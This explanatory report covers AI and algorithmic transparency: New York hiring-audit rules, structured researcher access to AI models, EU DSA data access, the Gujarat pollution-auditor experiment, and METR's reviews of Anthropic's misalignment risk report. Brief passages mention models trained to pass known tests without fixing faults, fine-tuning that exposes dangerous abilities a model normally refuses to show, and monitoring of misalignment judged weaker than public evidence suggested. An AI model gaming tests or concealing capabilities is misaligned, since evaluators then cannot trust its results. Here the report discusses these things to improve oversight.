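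Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), separate anti-discrimination laws determine what an employer must do about a bad result. As Wright and colleagues describe the theory behind the law, publishing the audits would let applicants avoid biased tools, and employers and vendors would then want fairer ones.

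A strict pass mark would also be unreliable for small groups. In a sample audit that the city included in its rules, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids misleading figures but leaves some of the smallest minorities with none.

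### What one applicant can't learn from it

One of the 340 women whom the software rejected might find the audit and read "0.75". If the software had selected women at the same rate as men, 80 would have got through instead of 60. The gap amounts to 20 of the 340 rejections, or about 6%, and she can't tell whether hers was one of them. The group figures also don't show whether the men and women who applied were equally qualified.

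She also can't tell whether the tool is good at choosing people. A program that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the lasting question about any screening method is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The city's audit doesn't have to address that question, or check for bias by age or disability.

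If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer may use a different cut-off, so even a perfect ratio can hide a large gap. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 75 of them are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

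The applicant also needs to know how the software compares with human recruiters. No law requires an employer to publish impact ratios for its recruiters, so a woman who asks for a person to read her application might be choosing a more biased process without knowing it.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

In autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. They did not apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

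| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for shops, warehouses and restaurants.

Students looking for an audit clicked through 19 pages on average, often without finding one. Some employers put the information in their website footer, others in a careers FAQ or a PDF. It often appeared among privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be bias audits actually were.

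None of the audits explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Employers don't have to tell readers that a lower ratio means a bigger gap between groups. *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The students found no audit for some 95% of these employers, but that doesn't show that these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

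The definition of a covered tool makes the problem worse because it depends on how each employer makes decisions. Suppose two companies use the same scoring software. One bases 60% of its decision on the software's score and 40% on a manager's reading of the application, so it has to publish an audit. The other weights the two equally, so it doesn't have to publish one. An applicant can't see these weights, and the law gives her no formal way to challenge a company's decision about whether its tool is covered.

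When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 completed their survey, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some employers, on the other hand, posted audits they didn't need to. One included a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. The 18 audits therefore don't reliably show how many employers the law covers, and nobody can calculate what share of covered employers comply.

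Employers also have a financial reason not to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits they collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market do worse than that, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is, though this evidence doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad results.

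### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so this result conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to. The city's sample audit has 23, and its ratio for Native American women would alone put it among the 53%.

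Missing data also makes some of the ratios in the collection unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In the invented example above, suppose another 100 applicants hadn't given their sex. If all of them were women whom the software rejected, the ratio for women would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If all were women whom it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.60. Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the rest, the share was 28%.

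The data in an audit may not come from the employer that posts it. The rules let an auditor combine results from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the company they were interested in. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standards. At least one audit used a random-number function to generate the scores of imaginary applicants, so ratios calculated from those scores don't show how the tool treats real people.

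An applicant would have little chance of spotting any of this. Six researchers needed hundreds of hours to find the audits, copy out the tables and check them. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old audit could compare the two.

### Weak enforcement, and a new commissioner in 2026

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. Its guide asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. People whose employers told them nothing are the least likely to have these details, even though they are the most likely to have a valid complaint.

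In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that sells bias audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

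The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had taken the 32 names from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Because a company that posted nothing couldn't get on the list, publishing an audit made an employer more likely to face scrutiny.

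This is partly because the city gave enforcement to an agency that was not equipped for it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had not had many complaints. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying, because most test calls did not reach the right place.

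Wright and colleagues understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's review found that the law allows such investigations but that the department rarely conducted them. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the review's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of posted audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, the change most likely to reach employers that publish nothing.

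Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became the department's commissioner in January 2026, and the department later got more money and staff. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early action on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, but doesn't mention the hiring law. By October Levine was stressing the use of existing laws to regulate AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies preparing for a more active department to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Given these signs of intent, enforcement of Local Law 144 may well increase,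 but none of them shows that more employers are publishing audits.

The laws that are supposed to deal with a bad ratio may be getting weaker. Burrows warns that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, the kind of bias the city's audits measure.

### What clearer wording could fix

The law would need five repairs before applicants could rely on it, and few of them involve writing. The remedies in the table draw on proposals by Wright and colleagues and by Gerchick and colleagues, and on the Comptroller's review.

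| Failure | Example | Possible remedy | Would a clearer audit page help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in coverage | Audits can ignore age and disability | Extend the law to more groups | No |
| Employer's discretion | Two companies use the same tool, but only one has to publish | Cover any tool that scores applicants, however the employer uses the score | No |
| Hard-to-find page | An audit sits among privacy notices | Put every audit on one city website, and at a standard address on each employer's own site | A little, through a standard title |
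| Number without a decision attached | An applicant reads "0.75" and has no right to another process | Let every applicant opt out, and publish ratios for human reviewers too | Partly |
| Weak enforcement | The city waits for complaints that don't arrive | Have trained staff look for violations | No |

Suppose an employer replaced "impact ratio: 0.75" with "Our software selected 15 of every 100 women and 20 of every 100 men. We may go on using it. You can ask for a person to assess you instead, but we may refuse." Almost any applicant would understand that, but she could do little about it except apply elsewhere, and an employer that has published nothing might be using the same software. If applicants avoid companies that publish poor ratios, companies that hide theirs could benefit.

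Civil rights groups and employment lawyers are better placed than job applicants to use the audits, because they can compare many employers and bring cases. A single city website listing the audits would save them most of the searching. It would also make publishing riskier for employers, who could respond by deciding that the law doesn't cover them. Wright and colleagues discuss a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to employers that publish honest results. That might lead more employers to publish bad ratios, but it would also reduce the pressure to fix them. Narrowing employers' discretion over whether the law covers them first would make the protection less necessary, since fewer could avoid publishing.

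The law may do some good even if no applicant reads an audit, if having to measure a tool makes an employer reconsider using it. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. It is unknown whether this made its hiring there fairer, because the law doesn't require audits of the people who do the screening instead.

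## Access for vetted researchers in place of publication

New York's hiring audits give ratios without the applicant records behind them, so readers can't check the arithmetic or find out what happened to applicants whose sex wasn't recorded. An employer can't post those records publicly, because they contain thousands of people's private details. But it could let a few researchers examine them under supervision and publish what they found.

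Giving vetted researchers access to a model instead of publishing it is called structured access. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed it for AI models in 2022 as a middle course between releasing a model and keeping it secret. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes a definition in which a developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to build "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should stop users from doing harm with the system and from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or copying it.

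An ordinary chatbot fits the definition of structured access, since customers can question the model but can't download it. Structured access adds to transparency when a researcher gets something customers don't, such as a version without the safety filters or a look at the training data.

### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what the researcher can see. The table applies its categories to the invented chatbot for a city benefits office.

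| Access | What the researcher gets | A question she could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She sends questions and reads the answers | Does the chatbot wrongly turn people away more often when they write in poor English? |
| Grey-box | She also sees some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word | Was the chatbot close to giving the opposite answer? |
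| White-box | She can inspect all the internals and retrain the model | Which internal steps lead to the wrong answer, and can the model do dangerous things that it normally refuses to do? |
| Outside-the-box | She sees the training data, code, documents and the developer's own tests | Did the training data include letters from people with poor English, and did the developer already know about the problem? |

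Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other kinds of access. A model card is a limited form of it, because it describes the data and tests but doesn't let the reader examine them.

Black-box testing works well for finding common errors but poorly for finding rare ones. If a researcher asks 1,000 randomly chosen questions and sees no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would produce about 3,000 serious failures daily. Some failures also depend on an odd phrase that testers are unlikely to type.

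A researcher with white-box access can calculate, rather than guess, how a small change to a question would alter the answer, and use that to find questions that make the model fail. She can also retrain the model briefly to look for hidden abilities. If a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison starts doing so after a little training on unrelated material, it already had the knowledge.

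Black-box testers also can't distinguish a model's behavior from that of the software around it. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters to any company that builds a product on the same model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

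Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always report how much access they had, because finding no serious problems means much less after black-box testing than after a full inspection. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers and would benefit from more access. Their argument still rests on known techniques, but they do not estimate how many faults black-box audits have missed.

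Outsiders can answer many of their questions with only black-box access. A civil rights group could test hiring software for bias against women by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But employers buy this software privately, so the group would need permission even for this access.

### What researchers said they need

In a Centre for the Governance of AI study, Bucknall and Trager examined which kinds of access published safety research had used and interviewed AI researchers about their work. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to the most capable models. Others could show that a model behaved in a certain way but couldn't explain why, because they didn't know how the developer had built or trained it.

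Sending questions and reading answers was enough for many tests of what models can do. The researchers expected to need more access for future models, and those who study a model's internal workings already needed it.

The report recommends that developers build a "research API", a special connection to their models for approved researchers. It would offer more than the connections that ordinary software developers use:

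- **Facts about the model**, including its size, its training data and exactly which version the researcher is using.
- **Word probabilities**, with control over how the model chooses among possible words.
- **Stable versions** that stay available after a newer model comes out.
- **Retraining**, so that researchers can see how further training changes the model.
- **Model families**, meaning related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Comparing them can show what caused a behaviour.

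Stable model versions would probably reveal the least to competitors, and they would help researchers a great deal. Anthropic replaced its Fable 5.1 model after ten weeks, which is less time than many studies take.

The list reflects the needs of technical specialists in 2023. Job applicants, patients and benefit claimants might put other things first, such as a way to get one suspicious decision examined.

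### Article 40: a legal right to ask

Researchers who want access to an AI model usually depend on the developer's goodwill. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them a legal right to request data from the largest online services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how this right works.

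Researchers can ask for data that the public never sees, such as what individual users were shown, the results of experiments on new features, and archives of removed posts. They must use it to study "systemic risks" in the EU or how well a company deals with them. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights.

A request goes through these steps:

1. A researcher applies through an EU website. She must belong to a research organisation, which can be a non-profit body as well as a university.
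2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or gives reasons for needing longer.
3. If it approves, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data by a set date and under set conditions. It also publishes an overview on the website.
4. The platform can object.
5. The researcher gets the data, does the study and publishes the results free of charge.

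Researchers must show in their application that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and disclose who is funding it. They must also explain why the study needs the data they request for the length of time they request it, and how they will protect privacy and confidential information.

Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does most of the work because so many technology companies have their EU base in Ireland. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) says that it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own country's regulator, but that regulator only gives an opinion, and Coimisiún na Meán decides.

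Platforms can object on only two grounds. The Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives them 15 days to argue that they don't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of their service or their confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator then considers how well founded the claim is, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it.

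Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations can change how a researcher gets access, but they aren't an automatic reason to refuse it. For example, she might have to analyse the data on a secure system that logs her activity and guards against copying. This lets her use the data while it stays hidden from rivals. A regulator also checks claims of commercial secrecy, whereas under the fracking rules operators decided which chemicals were trade secrets and nobody checked.

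If the regulator rejects a platform's objection, the platform can request mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. Still, 80 working days of vetting and up to 65 of mediation can total 29 weeks, not counting time for the objection itself or a lawsuit.

The public overview lists the research topic, the platform, the data requested and the conditions of access. It does not have to include the findings, which researchers can publish anywhere that is free to read. Approval doesn't require a summary for lay readers.

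### 49 applications and no approvals

The scheme began late. According to *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* by AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, the right of access was supposed to apply from February 17, 2024. AlgorithmWatch requested data that day on chatbots and the coming European Parliament elections, but the detailed rules did not take effect for another 20 months.

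Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission described them as still under assessment, although Ireland had refused at least one application in February. Under the 80-day rule, regulators had to decide on all 49 by about the second week of September, except where they had asked for more time. On September 16, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any, according to notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

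Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), however, write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, published the same month, that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access as a vetted researcher to investigate Google. On its own page, AlgorithmWatch says only that it had made a request, so they are probably referring to the application.

The refusal in February shows how much an application requires. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their attempt to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team had two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of the three had taken part in a trial run of the procedure. They applied on the day the website opened and waited nearly four months for an answer. The Irish regulator found they had failed five of the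 seven criteria.

The team members worked full time at universities, but they hadn't proved they were researchers because their proof wasn't in English or Irish. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, assesses documents only in those languages, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The team had also said too little about its commercial independence, its security, its reasons for wanting the data and what it would make public.

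Goanta and Iamnitchi now see an application as a legal procedure that a university runs, with lawyers, data protection officers and security staff involved from the start. They accept the heavy burden of proof because the data is so sensitive, and they admit they applied before much of the guidance existed. Later applicants should find it easier. But if a team this experienced failed most of the criteria, a small charity without a legal department has little chance of succeeding alone.

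A second route under Article 40 covers data that is already public, such as posts. Researchers don't need a regulator to vet them for this route, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that a platform can't turn them down just because they have no affiliation. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A campaign group will find this route much easier, but can't use it to learn what the platform showed to whom.

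AI chatbots will soon come under the scheme too. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers could then request data on, for example, how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. It is less clear whether they could ask about conversations where ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including these as a related system, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

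### Access at AI companies

Where Article 40 doesn't apply, AI developers mostly decide who studies their models and how closely. Paying customers get black-box access. Some outside evaluators get more by agreement, often before a model's release. They include Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, and METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025.

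Some companies offer special access for using a model as well as for studying it, as Anthropic does with Mythos, the less restricted version of its model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have let anyone download the weights of some of their models. Researchers with suitable computers therefore have white-box access to those models, but they get little of the outside-the-box information.

Developers have real security reasons to be cautious about their closed models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators lack the information to do their work properly.

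The report sets out seven kinds of security risk. They range from someone stealing or tampering with the model to mundane problems, such as a stolen password or an evaluator's account that still works after the project ends. A table rates how serious each risk is for six types of access, from asking the model questions to inspecting its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. For each risk, the report suggests controls and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The basic rules, familiar from computer security, are to give people only the access they need and to end it on a fixed date.

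Google supported the project, and the ratings are experts' judgements that nobody has yet tested against a record of real incidents. Still, the table makes it harder for a developer to refuse access by vaguely citing security, because an evaluator can ask which risk the developer is worried about and why the suggested controls would not be enough. An Irish regulator can ask a platform the same questions under Article 40 and overrule a poor answer, but an evaluator can only complain or withdraw.

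This gives developers considerable influence over what the public learns. A company that chooses its own evaluators can favour sympathetic ones or topics where it expects to do well. An evaluator that wants to see the next model also has a reason to avoid offending the company. Access can still produce unwelcome findings, as when METR saw confidential examples and concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

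### Legal protection for people who test without permission

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by testing a chatbot as ordinary customers, which requires nobody's approval but may break the company's terms of use. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot would help a teenager hide an eating disorder has to pose as that teenager and ask. The company could then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

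In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing the companies' systems in good faith. To qualify, researchers would have to follow rules, such as those on reporting the flaws they find.

This kind of safe harbour would help small groups most. A parents' organisation could test how a chatbot talks to children without needing a university's backing or the company's approval of its plan. It would still have only black-box access, but that is enough to count bad answers.

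Protection for good-faith research is weak if the company decides what counts as good faith, because it may accuse a researcher who embarrasses it of breaking a rule. An independent body could hear such disputes, or a law could define the protection so that companies can't withdraw it.

### When even the findings are dangerous

Sometimes researchers can't safely publish everything they find. Under graded release, they give full details first to those who can fix the problem, and tell everyone else only what is safe to share.

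A recent example is the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on December 5, 2026. The two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

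The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. That confirmation is more useful to most people than the mathematics would have been, because they can judge how far to trust a public body that did not make the discovery, even though they can't check a proof.

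A bank's security team is less well served, because it can't find out which algorithms are affected and replace those first. Publishing that information would also help anyone who wanted to attack the bank. For now the team can follow the general advice to move to the newer standards. Secrecy also keeps independent mathematicians from checking how serious the weaknesses are, so the companies should publish more once the most exposed systems have switched.

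### Whose questions get studied

The main objection to vetted access is that it helps people who already have expertise and institutions behind them. Outsiders benefit only if these researchers study what outsiders want to know and publish answers that non-experts can understand.

Experience with Article 40 supports part of this. Applicants need an affiliation and a security plan, and in practice they also need a lawyer. Goanta and Iamnitchi write that academics want data mainly for scientific publications, and a journal article may reach few of the people it concerns. A user who wants to know why a platform suspended her account can't use the scheme, because her case alone isn't a systemic risk.

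The first 49 applications focus on risks that matter to the public, such as the spread of illegal content, the transparency of advertising and AI features.

AlgorithmWatch's request is the clearest example of a question that came from outsiders. Google now shows AI-written summaries above its search results, and news organisations fear that readers no longer click through to their sites. AlgorithmWatch asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. Only Google can see the searches that end without a click, since publishers can count only their own visitors. AlgorithmWatch had already joined media organisations and other groups in a complaint to the German regulator, so those affected had helped to raise the issue.

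Much of this data also can't realistically be published, because a platform could not post what millions of people watched without violating their privacy. If outsiders have no access to the records, only the platform can study them. The objection is therefore a better reason to change who can apply and what they must publish than to abandon vetting.

Affected groups could help set the research questions. A regulator could ask parents' organisations, unions, publishers and patients' groups what they want to know, publish the list, and prioritise applications that address it. I know of no trial of this under Article 40, and no applications had been approved by September, so there were no studies to compare.

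The closest evidence comes from other settings. American community groups won more lending from banks when they had mortgage data relevant to their own complaints, though other causes contributed. The impact card, which ordinary people helped design, also worked better than a standard report, but that experiment tested the format of a document rather than the choice of research questions.

Small groups also need help with the application. Legal and security paperwork was much of the reason the Dutch team failed, and one specialist office could prepare that paperwork for many applicants, just as one reader could serve 10,000 savers. GESIS has begun advising applicants, and national regulators are writing guidance. Once regulators start approving requests, it should be possible to see whether applicants who had this help succeed more often.

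Outsiders still need a way to understand the finished studies. The EU website could publish a one-page answer to each research question beside the overview of the request, and researchers could test the page on the people who asked. A small publisher reading the answer to AlgorithmWatch's question should be able to learn roughly how many visits it is losing and how certain that figure is.

AI search tools can help with longer documents. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of platforms' yearly risk reports, which the news site Tech Policy Press built because it found the reports so long and legalistic. AI assistants can search the library, which gives page references to the originals. This saves journalists a lot of searching, but the tool can retrieve only what the companies and their auditors chose to write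 down. Someone with access to Google's data is still needed to find out whether Google's summaries are drawing readers away from news sites.

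## Outside auditors: pollution audits in Gujarat and METR's review of Anthropic

When a vetted researcher publishes a study, someone still has to read it. An auditor's verdict can save outsiders that work, but they then have to trust the auditor, who usually works for the organisation being audited. The best test of what makes auditors trustworthy is an experiment on 473 factories in India.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

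Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm.

On paper, the system had strict safeguards. The regulator certified each audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

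The prices suggested that many audits were fake. Factories and auditors told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged so little can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

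### Four changes to the audits

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 factories under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
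2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

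Even when only one reading in five is rechecked, the risk adds up for an auditor who cheats often. Someone who invents the numbers on ten visits has about an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old rules. Those factories' auditors did not know this might happen. The rechecks let the researchers compare auditors' figures with independent ones under both systems. The first two rows of the table cover fine dust from boilers. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

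| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but the rechecks showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, much as San Diego's restaurant scores clustered at the lowest score that earned an A. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than the rechecks showed.

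Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firms reported higher pollution under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from changing the rules, not from hiring more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations in an independent survey about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation here measures how much readings vary between factories. The average reduction was modest, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

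The experiment can't show which of the four changes were responsible for the results, because every factory under the new rules got the same set. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the rechecks. Randomly assigned auditors couldn't have afforded to take the measurements without a proper fee, and without rechecks they could have kept a higher fee and invented the numbers.

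People living near these factories could benefit from the audits without reading them. Duflo and colleagues think the factories cleaned up because they knew more reliable reports would now reach a regulator with the power to punish them. The regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of the factories in the year before the experiment. Equally reliable audits might have changed little if they had gone to someone without that power.

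Although the new rules improved the audits, they made no clear difference to how many factories filed a report. About three in ten filed none in each year.

### METR's review of one section

AI developers have started to let outsiders check some of their safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several ways its models could cause a catastrophe. One section is about misalignment, when a model pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. The section is more than 60 pages long and makes eight main claims, most graded in words such as "low", "somewhat likely" or "very unlikely". It includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but isn't an independent opinion because Claude is the family of models being assessed.

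Anthropic published the report with some passages removed and gave the internal version to the evaluation group METR. METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20. The reviewers worked only from the internal version and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

METR considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

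The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, even someone who had carefully read every public page would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and only a reader with more access could tell the public that the published evidence was misleading.

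METR based its agreement on limited capabilities rather than on safeguards. That basis holds only while capabilities stay limited, and developers are working hard to increase them. Each more capable model therefore needs a new assessment, whereas a verdict based on safeguards might have carried over to the next model. Anthropic has released newer models since July, and the October review doesn't show that they are safe.

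### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

In the spring, METR had given a similarly mixed verdict on the risk that Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had rated that risk very low, partly based on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse. In summarising the results, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

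METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still criticize the method behind it, though a lay reader may find this contradictory. A teacher does the same when marking a sum that has the right answer but faulty working, because the same method could give a wrong answer next time. For someone deciding whether to trust the company's future reports, the criticism of the method is more useful than the agreement.

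METR returned to the subject in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In both cases, a newspaper could truthfully report either that METR agreed with Anthropic or that it found fault with the company.

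Even an expert's summary loses a lot of detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is a fair ten-word summary, but it leaves out why METR thought the risk was low, how sure METR was, and which models it meant.

### Who chose METR, and who could edit it

For the October review, Anthropic gave METR the document and had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions.

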